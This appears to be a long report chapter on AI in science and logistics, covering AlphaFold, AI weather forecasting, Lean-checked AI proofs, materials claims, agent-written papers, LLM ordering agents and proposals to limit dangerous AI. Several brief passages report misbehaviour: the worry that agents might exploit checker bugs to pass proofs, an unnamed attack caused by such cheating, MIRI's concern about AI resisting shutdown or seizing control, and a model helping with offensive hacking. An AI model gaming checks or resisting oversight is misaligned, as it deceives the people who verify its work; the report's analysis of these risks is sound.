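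AlphaFold, a narrow AI system made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would spoil the fit. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 known structures. It then predicts each atom's position and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

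In a contest called CASP, held every two years, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 got a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. Google DeepMind and a European research institute later released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Experiments had covered about 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold predicted the positions of 58 percent with reasonable confidence.

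AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single structure for a protein, although many proteins change shape as they work. It can't reliably predict how a single mutation alters a protein, and it is of little use for stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. But a good fit doesn't show that blocking the protein would help a patient.

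Even AlphaFold's confident predictions need checking. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, compared them with measurements from crystals. The predictions with the highest confidence scores still had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about 10 percent of these predictions had serious errors.

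AlphaFold seems to have led to more experiments. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools first. But AlphaFold probably also helps directly, because the pattern from an X-ray experiment on a crystal is hard to turn into a structure without a good first guess, which AlphaFold supplies.

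### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services across Europe. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that a conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The centre makes this estimate by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates from the laws of physics how air, heat and moisture will move between them over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the last day of the forecast.

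ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, uses what it learned from decades of past weather, instead of solving those equations, to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Each prediction is fed back into the model to make the next, and making 40 predictions this way produces a ten-day forecast. ECMWF estimates that this uses about a thousand times less energy than the physics-based method.

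The centre began running the AIFS in its regular service in February 2025, alongside the physics-based model. In July 2025 it added a version that makes many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF reported that the AIFS beat the best physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, did better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 comparisons for 2019. Many of those wins were small, but together they leave little doubt that AI is now better than physics-based models at forecasting ordinary weather a few days ahead.

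AI forecasting is less reliable for the most extreme weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model was still better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict values closer to the old record, presumably because their training data contained nothing more extreme. ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, also used a grid of about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based model, so it could miss local detail. These are good reasons to keep running both kinds of model, since record-breaking weather often does the most damage.

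The AIFS also depends on physics-based forecasting. A physics-based model helped reconstruct the past weather that the AIFS learned from, and each AIFS forecast starts from the conventional estimate of the atmosphere's state. ECMWF is now testing a system that makes forecasts directly from observations, which would remove the need for that estimate. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) describes another model, which predicts river flow and could help with flood warnings.

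Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they can run a new model beside the old one for months before anyone relies on it. Longer-range forecasts are harder to check. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that ECMWF has started experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods, so it may take years to be sure that such a model has improved.

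### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI's most striking scientific results in 2026 were in mathematics. Within two weeks, it helped settle three famous problems:

- Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It holds that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out.
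- Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP. This means that a calculation called the permanent, which combines the entries of a square table of numbers, takes an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications for large tables, although the very similar determinant does not.
- An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no, because the model constructed one that doesn't.

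All three proofs exist in a form that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the language these proofs use, the person writing a proof spells out every definition and step. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

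Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable paper. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. But by the next day, dozens of people had run the code and several independent checkers had accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that also finished that day. On 25 November, another group posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's final test of it took five hours.

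*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the invariant subspace proof is only five pages long. The proof also has a formal version, and *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checkers accepted the formal version.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. AI can evidently also help find mistakes in ordinary proofs, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than a successful formal check.

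### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Someone could easily state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and that version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a different slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one whose proof Lean would accept.

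In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with theorems in Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have been misled. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers without code.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because experts had already put it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which AI agents formalised in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading those carefully takes work, but far less than reading the 15,000 pages of the original proof.

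The checking program could also have a bug. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, the same kind of cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's users now run proofs through several checkers written by different people, and two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false theorem.

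People may at first learn very little from a checked proof. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, but the late November draft relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true before they properly understand why. They can already use the result, since many published theorems assume it.

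The practical benefits are more distant. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the VP ≠ VNP result mainly interests complexity theorists for now. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs set slightly different minimums on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, both far below what the best known method uses. Fast checking made these results certain very quickly, but it didn't give them practical uses in medicine or farming.

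### Disputed materials

A new material is much harder to check. Chemists have to make it, confirm that they made what they intended, and then show that it is useful.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which was good evidence that some of the predictions were right. But Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many of the predictions were minor variations on known materials or contained rare radioactive elements that made them impractical for products.

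At about the same time, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. The software that identified the products from X-ray patterns had often mistaken a known compound with disordered atoms for a new one with ordered atoms. The robots had sped up the chemistry, but specialists still had to work out what the products were.

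Even if robots never made such mistakes, the A-Lab would need about 300 years at that speed to attempt all 380,000 crystals. More laboratories and better predictions about which crystals are worth making would help, but just predicting more crystals would not.

Claims about how much AI helps materials research are also hard to check. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large company. Those with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patent applications. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

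The fault lay with the study rather than with any AI tool, so this doesn't show that AI is useless for finding materials. But the company was anonymous and its data were confidential, so readers had no easy way to test the figures. MIT took about six months to disown the paper publicly, whereas mathematicians had certified the Riemann proof in a day.

### Papers written by agents

Some research questions have no single right answer to check against. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions as part of a project called CRUX. They took the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers could also judge the agents' work with unusual expertise.

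Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas much like the original researchers', but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

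The agents repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their results instead of redesigning the research. A second test on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But these factors seem unlikely to explain such low scores, especially since AI reviewers also rejected the drafts. Models released since then may do better. For now, the results fit the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

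Ordinary peer review would have been a much weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted. If a bad paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

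### More papers on fewer topics

Individual scientists seem to benefit from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers, dating from 1980 to 2025 in the study's latest version. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

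But the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used software to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work.

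Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data best explained how much researchers used AI on a topic. AI was much more common where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding and popularity were almost unrelated to its use. AlphaFold and the AIFS fit this pattern. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures, and the AIFS learned from decades of weather records. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have much less data, and scientists may neglect them if AI makes other work more rewarding.

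A spread 4.63 percent smaller is a modest difference, and the study compares AI papers with other papers rather than science with and without AI. If AI users write three times as many papers, science as a whole could still cover more topics than before. Already productive scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues still found the gains when they compared people at similar early career stages, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate today's language models.

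*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and long term, although the results depended heavily on how researchers used AI. The two findings are compatible because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same few subjects.

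### Using answers from a model nobody trusts

People can benefit from a model without trusting it when its work is easy to check. Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so it would accept a correct one from Mythos 5 despite what that model did to other people's computers. People still have to contain the model and its code. When Buzzard examined Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in a sandbox because code written by AI could in theory delete his files.

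The same rate of AI progress can be manageable in one field and overwhelming in another, so it is a mistake to treat AI's pace as a single number. In mathematics, the capacity to check AI's output can grow almost as fast as the output itself, because anyone who wants to check more formal proofs can buy more computing power. In materials science, faster AI mostly adds to the list of crystals that nobody has made.

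People can also make checking faster. Kapoor and colleagues complain that discussions of AI in medicine often stop once someone points out that clinical trials are slow, instead of turning to how to speed them up. Formal proofs are quick to check today because volunteers spent years building Mathlib, and protein prediction improved partly because CASP had been running blind tests since 1994. Similar investment in laboratories and shared data might help materials science more than a better model would.

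But a correct answer can still be dangerous. A method of breaking widely used encryption, for example, does more harm if it works. MIRI's main question is whether an AI system would behave well once it had a real chance to take control, and no equivalent of the Lean kernel exists to check that.

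## Benefits in logistics

Logistics is the work of getting goods to the right place at the right time. Companies quickly find out whether an ordinary decision was a good one, because a driver who follows a poor route comes back late the same day. Even with this quick feedback, AI's contribution is hard to measure, because many of the gains come from mathematical methods that are decades old and most of the published figures are companies' reports on their own results.

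### Calculating and learning

A delivery company has to choose the order of each van's stops, how much stock to keep, how robots move around a warehouse and who works when. The number of options grows very fast. A driver can make 10 stops in about 3.6 million orders, and 11 stops in about 40 million.

The older approach is called operations research. A person writes down the goal, such as the lowest mileage, and the limits, such as promised delivery times, and a computer searches for a good solution. A learned model instead uses patterns in past data to predict, for example, how many boxes of a medicine a clinic will need next month. Many modern systems use a learned model to predict demand and an older method to decide what to send where.

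ORION, the delivery company UPS's routing system, uses operations research rather than machine learning. It chooses the order of stops for about 55,000 American drivers, who each serve around 150 customers a day. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) explain in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* that ORION repeatedly rearranges parts of a route to look for a cheaper one.

The first version failed. Its routes changed so much from day to day that drivers had trouble finding packages in their vans, and it scheduled deliveries to businesses at the end of the day, when they expected a pickup. UPS gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or give up. The team then limited how far each customer could move from their usual place in the delivery sequence, discouraged left turns and zigzags across busy streets, and corrected the maps.

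UPS's routing program, ORION, cost more than $295 million, and UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, puts the savings by December 2015 at more than $320 million. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS expected to drive 100 million fewer miles a year, or about 1,800 per driver and roughly 7 per driver each working day. These figures appear to come from UPS itself, but 7 fewer miles a day is easy to believe.

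### Amazon's warehouse robots

In mid-2025, Amazon announced DeepFleet, a learned model for coordinating its robots. The company had just deployed its millionth robot, and its fleet worked at more than 300 sites. Amazon said DeepFleet would improve the robots' travel time by 10 percent but didn't explain how it reached that figure, which Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes as an estimate.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, followed a month later. It compares four designs by how well they predict robots' movements over the next minute. The design that did best on most measures predicted paths about 9 metres from the real ones on average, and its estimate of the time lost to congestion was off by 3.4 percent. Such predictions are useful, but the paper describes better routing and scheduling as later applications, so its tests don't show whether the 10 percent figure is right.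 Even if it is, customers would notice a much smaller improvement, because robot journeys are only one part of a delivery.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

The best independent evidence that learned models improve logistics comes from Sierra Leone. The country gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but its clinics receive them only once a quarter. One clinic could run out while another had more than it could use before the medicine expired.

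*Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, by Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, describes a system for distributing medicines to clinics. A machine learning model predicts each clinic's demand. Because it has an average of only 28 reliable records for each product at each clinic, it also learns from similar products and other clinics. Linear programming, a method from the 1940s, then divides the available supply so that as few patients as possible go without medicine.

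In 2023 the government tried the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen by a randomised schedule. Patients there received 19 percent more medicine than the researchers expected from trends in the other districts, with no increase in supply. The server costs $30 a month. The government soon extended the system nationwide, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that it now covers more than 70 products and reaches about two million women and children. A later version of the study, *Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning*, appeared in *Nature*.

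The test covered only five districts in one quarter, and several of the researchers worked for the government bodies that used the system. The researchers measured how much medicine patients received, not how many recovered. The old system was a spreadsheet that made poor forecasts, so a simpler replacement might have achieved part of the gain. But the new system did better on past data than several alternatives, including a linear program from the World Health Organization.

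Better allocation can't make up for medicine that nobody supplies, and Sierra Leone depends largely on donations that vary from quarter to quarter. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) argues more broadly in *AI will not "launch" again* that people can now solve logistics problems on a scale never possible before, and that the remaining problems are mainly ones of governance.

### How small changes grow along a supply chain

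UPS, Amazon and Sierra Leone's government each used these systems to make decisions within their own networks. Most goods pass through several companies, each of which sees only part of the supply chain. This can produce the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders vary more than customer demand, and increasingly so at each step away from the customer. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after noticing that customers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate while retailers' orders rose and fell much more.

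Orders can vary more than sales even if nobody panics. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 units a day and forecasts its sales by averaging the last five days. Orders take two days to arrive, so it aims to have two days' worth of forecast sales in stock or on the way. One day it sells 110 units. The average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the shop orders 114 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the shop orders only 96. Its orders ranged from 96 to 114, while its sales ranged only from 100 to 110.

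Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large the effect is. If *L* is the *lead time*, the number of periods an order takes to arrive, and *p* is the number of periods in the average, then

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

where variance (Var) is the average squared distance from the mean. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, as in the shop, the ratio is 2.12, which makes a typical swing in orders about 46 percent larger than a typical swing in sales. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same four researchers, explains that this version of the formula assumes that sales in one period don't depend on sales in the one before. It is exact for a shop like this one, and a minimum for a shop that also keeps adjusting a safety stock.

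If each company forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply along the chain. If every company can see what customers are buying, it is the lead times that add up, and the variance grows more slowly. This is the variance of orders compared with customers' demand when each company has *L* = 2 and *p* = 5:

| Companies in the chain | Without shared sales data (at least) | With shared sales data |
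|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Supply chains can be hard to control even when every company in them follows a sensible rule. Together, four such companies turn fairly steady demand into orders with at least 20 times the variance. Sharing data cuts the increase by more than half but doesn't eliminate it.

A single company can also lower the ratio from 2.12 to 1.48 by cutting the lead time from two days to one, or to 1.22 by averaging over 20 days instead of 5. With the longer average, however, the company takes longer to notice a real change in demand. AI would therefore help if it made deliveries faster, but could make the swings worse if it only made companies react more strongly to each day's sales.

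### Language models that place orders

Several researchers have tested language models on supply chain ordering. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order or make. They pay for both unsold stock and late deliveries, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

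In the best set-up, AI agents had costs up to 80 percent lower than those of more than 100 students who had played the same game in teams. But the agents' results varied a lot between identical runs. Over 30 runs, the costs of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. In tests with Qwen-3 4B, a small model that did much better on average, slight differences in early orders grew over time and along the chain, even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip".

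Asking Qwen the same question 100 times and using its most common answer didn't make the orders much steadier. This suggests that the model lacked a good rule for ordering, because random errors would mostly have cancelled out. A spending limit worked better, lowering Qwen's average cost by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent. Training a single model on the experience of all four companies lowered the average cost from 1,585 to 952. But when Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Companies that each improve their own agent could therefore make the whole chain less stable.

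Students are also an easy standard to beat, since many companies already use ordering software. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared four newer models with an old rule that always orders enough to bring stock back to a fixed target. It also tested how the models responded to a warning that a typhoon had a 50 percent chance of closing an importer's supply port, followed by an update four days later.

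| Model running all four companies | Extra cost in normal weather, compared with the old rule | Average cost added by the typhoon warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 169 |

For comparison, a whole run under the old rule cost about 593 in normal weather. All four models did better than a formula that imitates human players, which fits the results from the Beer Game. The old rule had an unfair advantage, because Joo and colleagues had tuned it to a pattern of demand they knew exactly. They ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so the same models might do better at a higher one.

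The warning should have helped, because a version of the old rule that made the importer stock up slightly saved about 6 on average. But most of the models ordered far too much, including for the retailer and wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly. The test used just ten patterns of demand, so the added cost is clearly more than chance only for the two Claude models.

In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), three smaller models ran a similar supply chain, and the variance of the last supplier's production was 13 to 179 times that of customers' demand. This is weak evidence about any particular model, because some of the ratios changed by a factor of up to 17 when Amar repeated the same games. The program also recorded an order of zero when a model failed to answer, which happened in 22 of one model's 288 decisions in the first round. A company using software like this would stop buying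 during an outage and might then order too much to catch up.

### When many companies make the same mistake

An outage at one company is usually a small problem for everyone else, but if hundreds of companies rely on the same model or supplier, an outage there would make them all stop ordering at the same time.

Shared errors of judgement also add up. Suppose 100 companies each misjudge their needs by about 10 units. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about 100 units. If all the companies use the same model and make the same error, the total is wrong by 1,000. Each company's error is about the same size in both cases, so testing the model at one company wouldn't reveal the problem.

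The closest experimental evidence is a calculation by Joo and colleagues that used the old rule instead of a language model. When only the importer overreacted to the typhoon warning, with four times the extra stock needed to cover the expected shortage, the added cost was 1.9 times the expected cost of the typhoon itself. When all four companies overreacted in the same way, the added cost was 13.6 times that of the typhoon. However, these companies were links in one chain, not competitors buying from the same suppliers. Each AI-run chain also used a single model, so the study doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

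Evidence from real supply chains is even more limited. It is unclear how many companies let the same language model place their orders, or how often such models make errors at the same time. The best real examples of many systems failing at once involve ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In 2017, the NotPetya malware shut down much of the shipping company Maersk's network. Maersk recovered partly because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, preserving a clean copy of essential data.

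Ordinary backups don't fully solve this problem. UPS runs ORION in two mirrored data centres so that one can take over if equipment fails in the other, but a mistake in the program would probably affect both. A company that buys the same model through two suppliers has a similar weakness. A better fallback is one that works differently, such as a simple stock rule or staff who can do the job themselves. UPS's van loaders once had to memorise up to three delivery routes each, but after 2003 the company introduced labels showing where to put every package. The labels made the job easier to learn, but they probably also left fewer people able to do it without the computer.

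Spare stock gives companies more time to respond, but it is expensive. A chain with little stock is tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, because a delay in one place soon causes shortages in the next. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, a three-day port closure raised costs by 19 percent in the chain that used the old rule and kept little stock, but by only 2.5 percent in the chain that imitated human players and kept much more. Even with the port closed, though, the chain with little stock cost 709, compared with 1,370 for the other. Keeping so much stock would not be worth it for most goods. But the simulation counts a late delivery only as a small daily charge, and the extra stock could easily be worth the cost for a medicine that someone needs to survive.

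## Whether the benefits can be had without the dangers

People have proposed three ways to keep AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers. Governments could allow narrow AI and forbid the most capable general agents. Developers could keep building general models but remove or block their dangerous knowledge. Or society could accept powerful models and strengthen its defences. An AI system can cause harm because a person uses it to hurt others or because it acts in ways nobody wanted, and an approach that addresses one of these problems may do little about the other.

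### When the same ability helps and harms

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described a simple case of dual use in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). A small American company had a program that proposed new drug molecules and scored them lower if they were likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers changed the scoring to favor toxic molecules. In under six hours the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

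The researchers didn't make any of these molecules, and a predicted molecule is far from being a weapon. But both uses depended on the same ability to predict toxicity, because the program couldn't avoid poisons without identifying them. The program was also a narrow system, so building only narrow AI would not have prevented this kind of misuse.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, so a model that is good at finding mathematical shortcuts may also find ways to read other people's messages. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased general models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them.

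The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They haven't published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Two days earlier, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That may still be true, because a weakness can make a code easier to attack without breaking it. But the trend is worrying. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a better attack on a proposed signature scheme and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The companies' findings, five months later, concern cryptography that people rely on.

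Finding such weaknesses also helps defenders. Cryptographers trust a code only after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, so a model that could not attack codes could not help test them.

### Keeping only narrow AI

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to keep most AI but forbid systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that these systems pose the worst danger. He calls the rest "Tool AI". Examples include a self-driving car, which acts on its own but does only one job, and a question-answering model, which may cover every subject but takes no action.

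Another chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes legal limits on the total computing that goes into a model (10²⁷ calculations) and on how fast it runs. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is much stricter. It sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval above 10²². The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that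 rate, a model trained at the limit after four years would be as capable as one trained with 81 times as much computing at the start.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty would explicitly permit narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and could allow special training runs for medical purposes. Narrow systems often need little computing; Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Even if the true figure were thirty times higher, MIRI's treaty would have let Google DeepMind train AlphaFold without seeking approval.

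A ban like this would address the danger that worries MIRI most, because a program that predicts protein shapes has no reason to resist being switched off. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse. A narrow system trained only on mathematics might find weaknesses in encryption, and the ban would have allowed the drug-design program of 2022.

It is also hard to keep a passive model passive, because ordinary software can turn it into an agent. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He therefore wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models, since people who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. Some narrow jobs also need broad knowledge. A self-driving car only has to drive, but to drive reliably it must handle almost anything that might appear on a road.

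Both proposals assume that today's models are safe enough to keep using. The full 2025 version of MIRI's treaty puts the number of existing models above its training limit at 50 to 100. It would let people keep using them, partly because nobody can recall weights that are already public. That was reasonable in 2025. But Scher and colleagues also warn that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments will have to control its use as well as further training. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026, and unreleased models can now help find flaws in the internet's cryptography. A treaty signed today might therefore have to restrict some existing models, which would be more intrusive than MIRI's draft and would give up more of the benefits.

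Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He answers that people can build more powerful AI later if it turns out to be safe, but they can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, though it is little help to someone who is already ill.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers could instead build general models that never learn the most dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, and the models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They were also much harder to teach the missing material afterwards than models that had learned it and then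 been trained to suppress it.

The main limitation is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it that information. Filtering therefore protects less when the model can search the internet, as most agents can.

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual fragments of text from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered one to become equally good with medical text, and it lost less of its other knowledge than it would have if they had removed whole documents. The method also worked better on larger models. However, all of these models were far smaller than frontier models, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing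 facts from the text that remained.

Filtering also causes a problem in medicine, because it removes a fact for everyone, whatever they want it for. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine. Developers could train two versions and give the complete one only to approved laboratories, but they would have to keep that version from being stolen.

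Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

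Moonshot still deserves some credit for its frank account of the reduction, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusual for a product launch, although nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights came out. The earlier Kimi K3 had no effective protection. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking tasks without objecting.

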